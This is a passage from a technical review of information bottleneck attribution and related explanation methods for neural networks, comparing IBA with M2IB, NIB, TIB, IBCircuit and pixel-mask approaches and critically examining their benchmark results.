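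They compared IBA with two established methods. LIME repeatedly removes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. Integrated gradients multiplies each input feature by its average gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one.

| Test set | Random scores | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
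| MNLI, same genres | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

IBA clearly leads on the reviews and on MNLI. Its lead on RTE is based on only 277 examples, and it does worse than both other methods on AG News. No method lowers the probability by as much as 0.04 on AG News, perhaps because so many words in a news article indicate its topic.

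In the comparison with IBA, limited memory restricted LIME to 100 altered copies of each text and integrated gradients to ten steps. A film review can have several hundred tokens, so LIME often had more coefficients to estimate than altered copies to use. Processing 25,000 texts took about 10 hours with IBA, 13 with LIME and 2 with integrated gradients.

Jiang and colleagues compared layers by repeating the test on 1,000 film reviews with the bottleneck after each layer in turn. Layers 8 and 9 gave the steepest falls in probability, followed by layer 1. Among the remaining layers, earlier ones generally did better. The tokens are still distinct after layer 1, so the scores there probably reflect the sentiment of single words. For layers 8 and 9, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that BERT loses little accuracy if it stops at one of them, and conclude that these layers hold a lot of information.

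The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so layer 9 cannot hold more information about the review than layer 1 does. The test shows how well the scores at hidden positions pick out the input words that matter. In one review, "liked" and "intrigued" scored highest at most layers, including layer 9. This is useful to know because attention could have moved their evidence to other positions by then.

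BERT classifies a text from a marker token at its start, so that token needs a separate check. Attention gathers evidence from the words into the marker layer by layer. If the marker holds enough evidence by layer 9, the optimiser can preserve it and cover every word with noise. The words would then get low scores even if they were important to the prediction.

### A caption in place of a class

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image–text pairs. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well the image and text match. There is no class label, so the cross-entropy term in IBA's loss cannot be computed.

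Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replace the label with the other half of the pair. Their method, M2IB, inserts one bottleneck in each encoder and optimises the two separately. For the image, it looks for the mask that achieves

max E[ cos(e_text, g(Z)) ] − β D_KL( P(Z|x) ‖ N(0, 1) ).

e_text is the caption's vector, and g is the part of the image encoder after the bottleneck. The formula for explaining the caption swaps the roles of image and text. The cosine comes from assuming that the caption's vector is normally distributed around the image's. The logarithm of that distribution contains −½‖e_text − g‖², which equals cos(e_text, g) − 1 for vectors of length 1.

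M2IB gives all of its noise a mean of 0 and one standard deviation σ, which the user chooses, whereas IBA matches the noise to each activation. Suppose a channel has the value 10 for every image, so it carries no information about any of them. With a half-open mask, the channel scores 0.32 nats under IBA, because its value equals its mean, but 12.8 nats under M2IB with σ = 1, because 10 is far from 0. Transformers often have a few channels with large values, and these can dominate the map.

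What a score of zero means also depends on σ. If σ² is 0.1, a fully closed mask still scores 0.70 nats per activation, because the noise is narrower than the reference distribution. Wang and colleagues tried values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and chose σ = 1 for everyday captions, which avoids this problem. But CLIP gives no yes-or-no answer, so it is unclear how far the similarity can fall before the mask has destroyed the "prediction". There is therefore no natural way to test the guarantee for blank areas.

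M2IB takes 100 runs of the network and 1.2 seconds per image–text pair, compared with 7.8 seconds for RISE. Wang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions, and on 500 chest X-rays with radiologists' descriptions. On the X-rays, the maps' overlap with boxes around the findings was 22.59%, barely ahead of an attention-based method at 21.65%. The lead was larger in a variant of remove-and-retrain. Fine-tuning CLIP on web images after removing the pixels M2IB scored highest raised CLIP's loss by 10.59%, compared with 7.66% for the best rival. Wang and colleagues had also used this measure to choose the layer, β and σ, though on separate pairs. The maps changed, as they should, when Wang and colleagues randomised CLIP's weights.

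In one example from Wang and colleagues, M2IB marked several occurrences of the same object, where IBA might have marked only one. M2IB's use of cosine similarity may be part of the reason. Once a classifier is almost certain of "dog", a second dog can hardly lower the cross-entropy, but it may still bring the image's vector closer to the caption's. However, M2IB's maps for a sea and a bridge highlighted only part of each. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies on a few patterns in these images, and they note that a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area.

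### What remains when the noise goes to zero

Besides the lack of negative scores, Zhu and colleagues object to the random noise in M2IB and IBA and to the influence of β. Their own method, NIB, uses one number λ for the whole layer and does not optimise it:

Z(λ) = λR + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

It takes λ from 0 to 1 and adds up how much each activation contributes to the change in similarity S along the way. The score of position i, summed over its channels c, is

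A_i = Σ_c ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂Z_ic) (∂Z_ic/∂λ) dλ.

Zhu and colleagues then let σ go to zero, which leaves Z = λR. The derivative of Z_ic with respect to λ is now simply R_ic, so

A_i = Σ_c R_ic ∫₀¹ ∂S(λR)/∂Z_ic dλ.

This is the formula for integrated gradients, applied to a hidden layer with zero as the blank input. The scores add up to the similarity at R minus the similarity at zero. For example, let the similarity be S = 2a − b, where a = 0.2 comes from a dog and b = 0.1 from a cat. The dog scores 0.4 and the cat −0.1, which adds up to the similarity of 0.3. The negative score is an advantage over IBA, but the scores are in units of similarity instead of bits.

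Without noise, lowering λ doesn't gradually narrow the bottleneck. With noise of standard deviation σ, an activation with variance 1 passes ½ ln(1 + λ²/σ²) nats. For σ = 0.001, this is 6.9 nats at λ = 1 and 4.6 at λ = 0.1, and both figures grow without limit as σ shrinks. In the limit, anyone who knows λ can recover R exactly by dividing, unless λ is zero. CLIP effectively does something similar, because each layer rescales every token to a standard size before the attention step. Information is therefore lost only when λ reaches 0, although Zhu and colleagues present the whole path from λ = 1 to λ = 0 as a bottleneck closing.

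IBA's guarantee no longer holds either, because noise never replaces a region while the prediction stays the same. A score of zero can mean that positive and negative contributions cancel out.

NIB has no β, but its results still depend heavily on the layer. One test keeps only the highest-scoring words of a caption and measures the confidence drop, here the fall in cosine similarity in hundredths. A smaller drop is better. With ImageNet class names as captions, the drop was 0.42 at layer 9 and 3.50 at layer 5. The number of steps in the integral also matters. On Conceptual Captions, the drop rose from 0.21 with 5 steps to 0.47 with 20, so NIB did worse on this test with more steps, even though they should bring the sum closer to the integral.

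The image results depend on the β chosen for M2IB. At M2IB's usual β of 0.1, NIB had the smaller drop on Conceptual Captions, 0.94 compared with 1.12. But an appendix shows that at β = 0.01, M2IB's drop falls to 0.87, and M2IB also beats NIB on the other two datasets. This supports the complaint that M2IB's results depend on β, but it weakens the claim that NIB produces better image maps.

### Captions that do not match

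M2IB will produce a map even for a mismatched pair, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "a red bus". Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call such maps forced explanations. This matters in practice because large collections from the web contain many mismatched pairs. Huang et al. cite an estimate that more than half of the clips in one video dataset don't match their captions.

Their analysis treats a dataset as a mixture of matching and mismatched pairs. A fraction φ matches, and the information that Z carries about the other half of the pair splits into three terms:

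I[Z;Y] = φ I_match + (1 − φ) I_mismatch + a term for the dependence on which kind of pair it is.

Maximising the total therefore also rewards accidental associations in the mismatched pairs. This argument holds for a bottleneck shared by the whole dataset, but M2IB fits a separate mask for every pair, so a bad caption elsewhere cannot affect the map for a good one. A simpler explanation for a single pair is that some mask always maximises the similarity, however poor the match, and a colour scale stretched to fit each map makes its highest scores look important.

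TIB, the method of Huang and colleagues, learns a noise scale σ(x) for each pair. A small extra network predicts it from the hidden activations, and it enters both the noise and the loss:

Z = λR + σ(x)(1 − λ)ε,

loss = (d/2) ln σ² + E/(2σ²) + β D_KL.

E is the squared distance between the two vectors and d is the number of entries in each. Dividing by σ² gives the similarity less weight for pairs with a large σ, and the logarithm stops σ from growing indefinitely. Without the last term, the loss is smallest at σ² = E/d. A cosine of 0.3 gives E = 1.4 and a cosine of 0.1 gives E = 1.8, so σ² is only 29% larger for the poorer match. The final version also multiplies the first two terms by a power of σ² to stabilise training, which partly offsets the reduction in weight.

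Huang and colleagues found that σ² was larger for captions they had deliberately spoiled. They also used σ² to rank image–caption pairs by reliability, which worked better than a random order or averages for each type of caption. CLIP's own similarity score would be another obvious baseline, since it needs no training and they use it elsewhere to estimate how well a pair matches.

A test with known objects used RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each refer to one object. Some phrases had details removed, and others had a detail replaced. The table gives the percentage overlap between the map and the object.

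| Caption | TIB | M2IB | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.26 | 14.20 | 11.96 |
| Details removed | 14.21 | 11.76 | 9.72 |
| One detail replaced | 11.83 | 8.73 | 7.08 |

TIB has the best overlap in every row, though all the values are low. The test cannot show whether TIB avoids forced explanations, because Huang and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and keep only the values above 0.5 before measuring the overlap. A map that is nearly blank because the caption is wrong then counts the same as a strong one.

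### Why M2IB and NIB change places

Four papers report the confidence drop for text on Conceptual Captions, where lower is better. One of them, *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance* by Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic, adds a trained attention step to M2IB and reports a drop of 0.94 for this version.

| Reported by | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.06 | – | – |
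| Bourigault and colleagues | 1.03 | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.27 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

In Zhu and colleagues' test, NIB's drop is less than a sixth of M2IB's, but in Huang and colleagues' test it is larger than M2IB's. TIB also does worse than M2IB here, although it comes out ahead in most of the other comparisons in its paper. All four papers use the same version of CLIP.

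The papers use different protocols. Wang and colleagues and Bourigault and colleagues keep the top half of the tokens, while Huang and colleagues describe a threshold at the 75th percentile, which would keep only a quarter. Keeping fewer tokens should by itself make the drop larger, yet their figure for M2IB is the lowest of the four.

The learning rate is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues optimise the mask with a learning rate of 1 and ten copies of each pair, while Huang and colleagues use 0.01 and five copies. Both take ten steps with Adam, which at a rate of 0.01 move α by only about 0.1. If the mask starts where IBA's does, λ goes from 0.9933 to 0.9926 and the mask remains almost fully open. A small β also leaves the mask more open. In Zhu and colleagues' appendix, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces M2IB's drop from 1.71 to 0.93, close to Huang and colleagues' 0.90.

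Both groups write that the learning rate makes no significant difference. If that is true even at 0.01, the optimisation has little effect on how the tokens rank. With the mask almost open everywhere, a token scores highly mainly because its activations are large, whatever the image shows. Anyone using M2IB could check this by comparing its map with one made from the starting mask.

The learning rate cannot explain NIB's change from 0.27 to 1.13, because NIB has no mask to optimise. A small difference in settings is not enough to explain it either. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, moving from layer 9 to layer 8 raised the drop only to 0.37, and doubling the steps raised it only to 0.47. The choice of captions, the share of tokens kept and the filler for the missing tokens could all contribute. We won't know whether M2IB or NIB does better on text until someone tests both under the same protocol.

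### Noise on the parts of a network

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixing formula to find circuits, small sets of network components that carry out one task. In the language model GPT-2, the method adds noise to the output of each attention head, the unit that moves information between tokens. Each head has one λ for the whole task, learned over many prompts. The loss compares the full output distributions with and without noise, so, unlike in IBA, the optimiser cannot improve on the original network by suppressing wrong answers. The heads with the highest λ form the circuit. A second version gives a λ to every connection between components.

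Bian and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. In the first, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their method recovered the circuit known from earlier research better than three rival methods did. In the second, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Here, their circuits with few heads did worse than those of ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time. They suggest that this task is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. Leaving out the information penalty made the results on the first task only slightly worse, so most of the benefit came from preserving the output.

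All the methods so far add noise to a network that never encountered it in training. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, argues that this raises doubts about faithfulness, and instead trains a small vision transformer with the bottlenecks built in from the start. Each of its 36 attention heads sends its updates through a noisy channel, and the loss includes β times the information sent. Only attention moves information between patches of the image, so the penalty applies to all communication between them.

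On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network classified 69.2% of images correctly without attention, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified transformer. Letting the attention heads send about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more. An image has 196 patches, so even the larger amount is under 300 bits. IBA left about 57,000 bits in ResNet-50, but that figure covers everything in a layer, while Murphy counts only what the heads send. The later layers in Murphy's network could also learn to use a compact message.

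All 36 heads were active at β = 0.01, four at β = 4 and one at β = 10. The one left at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that resemble others in the same image. Murphy tested this by pasting 4, 16 and 64 copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, and the head's message shifted further with more copies. A head with this behaviour appeared in all three training runs.

In a network trained with noise, a head that transmits almost no information is unused, because the noise is part of the network's normal operation, whereas IBA can only show that a network could do without a region. But Murphy's results apply only to the newly trained networks, one for each value of β, and cannot explain a prediction by an existing network.

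## Is it better than optimising a mask over the pixels?

Before IBA, researchers searched for the smallest part of an image that a prediction needs by optimising a mask over the image. Their methods require no hidden-layer statistics or information theory. IBA has some plausible advantages over them, but in the most direct comparison, it does better on some tests and worse on others.

### How pixel masks work

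Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value m between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept). In their "deletion game", the optimiser looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score f collapse. In their "preservation game", it looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. With w as the weight of the penalty on area, the two losses are:

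deletion: w Σ(1 − m) + f(masked image),

preservation: w Σ m − f(masked image).

Khakzar and colleagues point out that IBA is a form of the preservation game, applied to a hidden layer. Fong and Vedaldi mostly used the deletion game. They tried replacing the masked pixels with a constant colour, random noise or a strong blur, and chose the blur for most of their maps.

Without further restrictions, the optimiser tended to find masks that fooled the network instead of hiding the object. In one example, it drew sharp shapes in the sky and left the pole it was supposed to delete. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarge it eightfold, penalise abrupt changes and shift it randomly by a few pixels at each step. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls such tricks key to visually compelling explanations.

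The result still depends on how heavily the loss penalises area and roughness, and there is no natural way to weigh these penalties against the class score. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) remove this trade-off by fixing the area. The optimiser looks for the smooth mask that covers a given share a of the image and gives the highest class score. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask values and penalises their distance from a list of zeros followed by ones. With ten pixels and a = 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones.

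They repeat this for areas from 5% to 80% of the image. The extremal perturbation is the mask with the smallest area that reaches the score of the untouched image when everything outside the mask is blurred. The masks are nearly black and white because the smoothing takes the largest weighted value in each neighbourhood instead of the average. A fully open point therefore stays fully open, whereas IBA's blur would lower an isolated open position to about 0.16.

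### The same mixture with a different penalty

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, came closest to IBA. They mix each pixel x with Gaussian noise n, whose statistics come from the training images:

y = s·x + (1 − s)·n.

This is IBA's mixing formula at the input, with s as the mask. The loss is

½ E[(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²] + w Σ s,

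where Φ is the classifier's score. The first term penalises any change in the score, so the optimiser gains nothing by raising it above its original value. IBA's cross-entropy rewards such increases.

The second term penalises the size of the mask, whereas IBA penalises the information that passes through. For a typical activation, lowering IBA's mask from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the penalty by 0.44 nats, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces it by only 0.01. A penalty on size falls by the same amount in both steps, so it pushes small values towards zero more strongly. Macdonald and colleagues also let the mask reach exactly zero, which IBA's sigmoid never does. Their penalty is therefore better suited to a guarantee about fully hidden pixels, although it doesn't measure information.

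They tested the method on 50 images of handwritten digits and 50 from STL-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Starting from noise, they restored the pixels in order of relevance and measured how quickly the original score returned. With few pixels restored, their maps did better than those of seven established methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad. On the photographs, other methods did better once more pixels were restored.

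Macdonald and colleagues also proved that the smallest sufficient set of inputs is hard to find, even approximately. Keeping all d inputs gives a set at most d times the size of the smallest. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a factor of d^0.99 in every case. The proof concerns binary inputs and worst cases, so typical photographs may be easier. But gradient descent doesn't guarantee the smallest possible mask, whether it works on pixels or on a hidden layer.

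| Method | Where the mask acts | What replaces the hidden parts | What limits the mask | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbations (2017) | pixels | usually blur | penalty on area | 300 |
| Extremal perturbations (2019) | pixels | blur | fixed area | 1,600 per area |
| Rate-distortion (2019) | pixels | noise fitted to the training images | penalty on mask size | – |
| IBA (2020) | hidden layer | noise fitted to the layer | penalty on information | 10 |

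### Do IBA's advantages hold up?

Schulz and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no other attribution method has scores with a unit. The formula gives scores in bits, but the practical benefit is an assumption, since the number depends so much on β and the layer. Pixel masks have a simpler measure, such as "20% of the image is enough to reach the original score". This figure also depends on settings such as blur strength, but a reader can picture it. Benchmarks that rank pixels don't measure any benefit from the unit, since doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

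IBA's guarantee for zero attribution scores rests on an argument that holds under the conditions already described, but a similar argument can work for a pixel mask. If a constant colour completely replaces a region and the prediction's score stays high, the network can make its prediction without that region, at least with this colour in its place. This holds for each replaced pixel, without the wide margin that IBA needs at a hidden layer.

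Blur gives a weaker guarantee because it doesn't remove all the information. With Fong and Vedaldi's setting of 10 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels lose more than 99% of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 100 pixels lose only 18%. A blurred lawn is still green, and the network may rely on the colour.

On the other hand, the extremal perturbations method accepts a mask only if the score reaches the chosen level, whereas IBA users have to run this check separately. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) lists this kind of quick validation as a general advantage of mask explanations.

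Fong and colleagues also claim that no smaller mask produces an equally high score. This holds only within their family of smooth masks, and only if the optimiser found the best mask at every area. They test six areas, so if 20% is the first that suffices, they have tried 10% but not 15%. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the sufficient size. That makes it less likely that an untested area in between would score very differently, but doesn't prove the claim.

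IBA's noise has the same mean and variance as the activations it replaces, so it should disturb the later layers less than a grey patch would. Schulz and colleagues argue for this choice but did not test it against alternatives. Their search over settings varied the amount of noise and the blur of the mask, but not the type of replacement. The evidence from pixel masks is mixed. Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant colours produced artefacts more easily than blur because they create sharp contrasts. But after they smoothed their masks and made them black and white, hiding the marked regions in 5,000 images quickly lowered the score with all three replacements.

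Masking a hidden layer does not require noise, either. Fong and colleagues also applied their mask to the 528 channels of a layer in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and set the discarded channels to zero. In one example, 25 channels were enough to reach the original score. Comparing zeros, blur and matched noise in the same layer, with the same mask and penalty, would show how much IBA's noise contributes.

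IBA may also have less freedom to find adversarial patterns, which change the output without hiding or revealing anything meaningful. Its mask has to work with ten different draws of noise at each step, so a precise pattern is hard to maintain. Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts serve the same purpose. But in VGG-16 IBA adjusts 401,408 numbers, whereas their coarse mask has 784. IBA can keep one channel and hide another at the same position, which can produce combinations that no photograph would. It also needs a blur to prevent grid patterns. A direct test would be to choose a target absent from the picture, such as "piano" for a photograph of a dog, and see how often the optimiser can make the network predict it.

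IBA's clearest advantage is its small number of steps. It needs 100 runs of the network per map, while Fong and Vedaldi's method takes 300 steps and an extremal perturbation takes 1,600 for each area, or 9,600 for all six. IBA also needs statistics for its layer, but these are computed only once. InputIBA loses most of this advantage because it adds two more optimisations.

### The direct comparison

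Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines, from random scores to Grad-CAM. None of them optimised a mask over the pixels, although Fong and Vedaldi's method for doing so had been available for more than two years. Chen and colleagues' 2025 comparison with IBA and InputIBA doesn't include such a method either.

Extremal perturbations localised objects better than IBA when Zhang and colleagues tested both on the same images for their InputIBA paper. Separate comparisons with Grad-CAM are misleading here because they suggest the opposite. On VGG-16, IBA placed 59% of its top pixels inside the object's bounding box, compared with 40% for Grad-CAM. In the pointing game, extremal perturbations scored about the same as Grad-CAM, with 88.0% against 86.6% on one collection of photographs and 51.5% against 54.2% on another.

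Their measure, the effective heat ratio (EHR), also uses bounding boxes. At a series of thresholds, it divides the total score inside the box by the number of pixels above the threshold, then summarises the results in one number. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the box covered less than a third of the image. They ran the insertion and deletion tests on 2,000 photographs, changing ten pixels at a time and turning deleted pixels black.

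| Method | EHR (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.045 |
| IBA | 0.356 | 0.713 | 0.090 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.421 | 0.676 | 0.135 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.283 | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.132 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.183 | 0.430 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.155 | 0.358 | 0.210 |

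(DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors.)

InputIBA has the best heat ratio and by far the best deletion score. On insertion, it differs from IBA by less than the standard error. IBA beats extremal perturbations on both insertion and deletion by many times the standard errors.

The heat ratio is weaker evidence. Guided Backpropagation ties with extremal perturbations even though it fails the weight randomisation test, so a map can get a high ratio without depending on what the network learned. The ratio also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues lowered all the scores inside the box to a quarter and left zeros outside, and the ratio fell. A nearly black-and-white mask therefore probably has an advantage over IBA's map, which fades towards the edges. For the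 heat ratio test, they also set the area of the extremal masks to 10% of the image because they knew the boxes were small.

The insertion and deletion tests probably put extremal perturbations at a disadvantage. These tests need a ranking of all the pixels, but a black-and-white mask gives nearly the same value to every pixel it keeps. Fong and colleagues faced this problem in the pointing game and solved it by adding up masks of four different areas and blurring the sum. Zhang and colleagues describe only a single default mask size for the insertion and deletion tests, and a combined map might have scored better.

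For remove-and-retrain (ROAR), Zhang and colleagues switched to CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, because the test requires so much training. For each method, they removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in nine steps. With integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. IBA and InputIBA did much better, and Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better still.

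Zhang and colleagues suspected that this lead came from smoothness. When they blurred InputIBA's maps, the gap closed. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the original gap is poor evidence that Grad-CAM or extremal perturbations had found more important pixels. The result fits the bias towards blurry maps that other researchers have reported for this test. The bias probably arises because scattered missing pixels are easier to guess from their neighbours than a solid missing patch is.

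InputIBA also did well on two other tests. On Sensitivity-n, it had the highest correlation of all the methods whenever the test masked more than about 100 pixels. In the second test, its maps changed quickly when Zhang and colleagues randomised VGG-16's weights. Fong and colleagues report that extremal perturbations also change under randomisation, so this test does not distinguish the two methods.

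Overall, the results show a clearer advantage over extremal perturbations for InputIBA than for IBA. However, they come from InputIBA's developers, and the ImageNet tests cover only VGG-16. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AttributionLab* that IBA's maps were more precise than those from extremal perturbations on a network built by hand.

### When one part is enough

In one of Zhang and colleagues' photographs, the extremal mask highlighted a dog's snout, which was enough for the prediction, while the maps from IBA, InputIBA and Grad-CAM also marked the ears. But IBA can in principle also miss relevant features when others are enough for the prediction, as the two-dog photograph illustrates.

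IBA's use of probabilities adds to the problem. In the earlier example with scores of 4 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", hiding the cat raised the probability of "dog" to 98%. If the noise then covered enough of the dog to halve its score, the probability would still be 88%. The optimiser can therefore remove much of the evidence for the target with only a small drop in probability. Extremal perturbations use the score before it is converted to a probability, so a mask has to restore the full 4.

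Fong and colleagues can also enlarge the area to see what the mask adds. At 5% of the image, the mask often keeps only the most distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk or the fretboard of a banjo. At 20%, it tends to cover the object more completely. In photographs with several animals, it gradually includes the others as the area grows. However, because the mask must fill a fixed area, a large one can include irrelevant background once it has covered all the evidence.

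The deletion game is another remedy, because the optimiser has to hide every part that would be enough by itself for the prediction. Inverse IBA applies this idea in a hidden layer. Khakzar and colleagues found that removing the areas it marked in a chest X-ray changed the output more than removing equally large areas marked by ordinary IBA. The deletion test across their dataset gave the same result.

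Deletion can miss evidence in the opposite case, when the network needs several objects together. If it needs both a spoon and a jar to recognise chocolate sauce, hiding either one destroys the prediction, so the optimiser may mark only the spoon. Fong and Vedaldi's mask did mark the spoon in such a photograph, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. They suggest that the network had learned to associate the sauce with spoons, which appear in many of the training images. Preservation would keep both objects if the network needed both, so running both games on the same image can help distinguish interchangeable evidence from evidence that works only in combination.

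## Do the maps show what the network uses?

There is no correct attribution map to compare with for an ordinary trained network, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. The evidence about IBA therefore comes from indirect tests and from artificial cases in which the researchers know which features matter. Several groups have also asked people to judge the maps.

### The 2020 benchmark

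Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the degradation test, they removed tiles of 8 by 8 pixels from the ImageNet validation images and recorded the probability p of the target class, rescaled as

s = (p − b) / (t − b).

Here t is the average probability for untouched images and b is the average for fully degraded ones, so each curve runs from about 1 down to 0. One curve comes from removing the least relevant tiles first, and the other from removing the most relevant first. The score is the area between them, so a random ranking gets zero.

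For the bounding-box test, they used 11,849 images in which the box covers less than a third of the picture.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, Per-Sample (β = 10/k) | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, Readout (β = 10/k) | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
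| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.460 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | – | 0.462 | – | 0.441 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

(Guided Grad-CAM combines the maps of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.)

The Per-Sample Bottleneck leads in every column. With larger tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, it scores higher than Guided Grad-CAM on VGG-16 (0.585 against 0.576) but slightly lower on ResNet-50 (0.571 against 0.577). The Readout Bottleneck does worse than Guided Grad-CAM on degradation with both networks and both tile sizes.

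Schulz and colleagues ran Sensitivity-n on 1,000 images with 8 by 8 tiles. The Per-Sample Bottleneck had the highest correlation for both networks once the test masked more than about 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels. The correlations were low for every method, at around 0.3. With fewer pixels masked, occlusion with squares of the same size did best, because its scores are by definition the drop in output when one square is masked.

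They also ran the weight randomisation test on 200 images and compared the maps using a standard image similarity measure that equals 1 for identical maps. Randomising only the last layer lowered the similarity of IBA's maps by about 0.4. The drop was larger for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation stayed similar even when much of the network was random.

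IBA's maps therefore depend on what the network has learned. Its formula also suggests why randomising the last layer doesn't change them completely. The number of bits depends partly on how unusual each activation is, and randomising that layer can change the mask but not the activations at the bottleneck.

### What the benchmark rewards

IBA leads the degradation test by only 0.007 on ResNet-50 and by 0.027 on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, changing β to 100/k lowers IBA's score by 0.038, which puts it just below Grad-CAM. Schulz and colleagues tuned only IBA for this test, which alone could explain the small lead on ResNet-50.

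The tuning did not use the box test or Sensitivity-n, so this objection applies less to their results. For the box test, Schulz and colleagues even included a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that does better on it than the usual one.

The tiles also suit IBA because each 8 by 8 tile matches one position of its feature map. Methods that score single pixels can lose information when the test adds up their scores. On ResNet-50, plain gradients scored 0.002 on degradation, while their absolute values scored 0.287. Positive and negative gradients cancel within a tile, which probably explains much of the difference.

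Schulz and colleagues note that removing the least relevant tiles first favours methods that find a region sufficient for the prediction. IBA's optimiser searches for such a region. In the photograph with two dogs, a map that marks only one dog loses nothing in this half of the test, because the marked dog keeps the probability high. The map loses points in the other half, where the marked dog is removed first, because the unmarked dog is still there to support the prediction.

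Both halves of the degradation test use altered images unlike those in the training data, which Schulz and colleagues call an inherent problem of masking. A method can also get a high degradation score while failing more basic tests. Guided Backpropagation scores higher than SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, even though its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, the strongest rival to information bottleneck attribution, combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

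IBA's widest lead, 0.152 on each network, comes from the box test, which measures localisation. Even there, the ranking depends on how the score is calculated. Schulz and colleagues also considered dividing the attribution inside the box by the total attribution, but plain gradients ranked first on ResNet-50 under that formula because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) raises a more general objection to such comparisons. Some methods explain the whole network, while others explain only its last part, which is much easier. In the 2020 benchmark, integrated gradients traced the prediction back to the pixels, IBA to a layer in the middle, and Grad-CAM only to the last convolutional layer. A fairer comparison would apply all the methods at the same depth.

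### Networks with known answers

Designing a dataset in which only certain features identify the class isn't enough to give a ground truth for attribution maps, because a network trained on it may not use all of those features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the edge objects, but right only half the time when shown only the central ones. A map that marked both objects would have matched the design of the data but misrepresented what the network used.

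They therefore set the weights by hand as well. (Several of the same researchers had developed InputIBA.) Their main network receives an image with four coloured patches and has to name the colour with the most pixels. It first detects each colour using ordinary network operations. For a whole number x, the expression

ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, where ReLU turns negative values into zero. Subtracting two such steps gives a detector I_N that outputs 1 only when x = N. The detector for a colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B is then

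C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2).

C is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three values match, and 0 if only two match. Convolutional layers add up the detections for each colour, and the network converts the totals into probabilities.

The correct map follows from this construction. Every pixel of the winning colour counts as +1, every pixel of another patch colour as −1, and the background as 0. With a for a map's score at a pixel and g for the correct value, Zhang and colleagues calculate

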